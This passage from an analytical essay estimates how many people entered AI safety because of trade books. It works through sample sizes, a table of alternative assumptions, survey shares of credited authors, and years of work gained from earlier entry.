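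Even a lottery would need to be large. If 1% of students without the book went into AI safety and the book raised that to 2%, an organiser with 1,000 students in each group would expect 10 entrants from one and 20 from the other. Ten additional researchers would be a very good result from 1,000 books, but chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap of that size. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, the organiser would need about 2,300 students in each group and would have to track nearly all of them.

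### A rough estimate for 1,000 entrants

Without such an experiment, the best anyone can do is make the assumptions explicit. Suppose that of 1,000 people who entered AI safety, 15% came through written content, half of those came through trade books, and half of the people who came through trade books would have entered anyway. Then about 38 people (1,000 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5) entered because of a trade book.

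This is only an illustration, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Owe entry to written content | Of those, trade books | Of those, would not have come anyway | Result per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% | 50% | 50% | 38 |
| Free texts did most of the work | 15% | 20% | 50% | 15 |
| Most readers would have come anyway | 15% | 50% | 20% | 15 |
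| Low throughout | 10% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| High throughout | 25% | 70% | 70% | 123 |

The starting point probably overstates the influence of trade books. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, Bostrom and Ord, the two who wrote trade books on AI risk, together received 24 mentions, against 68 for Yudkowsky, MacAskill and Singer. Using their share, about a quarter, instead of the half reduces the estimate from 38 people to 19.

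The 15% is the weakest of these numbers. In the funder's 2020 survey, it was the share of credit that respondents gave to written works, not the share of people who entered the field because of one. It could mean that 150 of the 1,000 people give all their credit to something they read and the other 850 give it none. It could also mean that 600 people each give a quarter of their credit to reading and the rest to friends, jobs and student groups, while the other 400 give reading none.

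The credit the 600 people gave to reading doesn't by itself show how many of them would have stayed away without it. The number could be anywhere from none, if friends and student groups would have been enough, to all 600, if each person needed every one of their influences. The survey also covered more than AI safety and writing about AI.

Counting people also leaves out the work gained when a book brings someone in early. In the starting example, another 37 or 38 readers would have joined the field anyway. If the book brought each of them in two years sooner, the field gained about 75 years of work. If the 38 who would not otherwise have joined stay for ten years each, they contribute about 380 years. Early arrivals therefore add modestly to the total, though they may have mattered more in the field's first years.

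The estimate also leaves out anyone a book affected only through someone else, such as a donor. Students at Russell's centre, for example, would count as recruited by a university.
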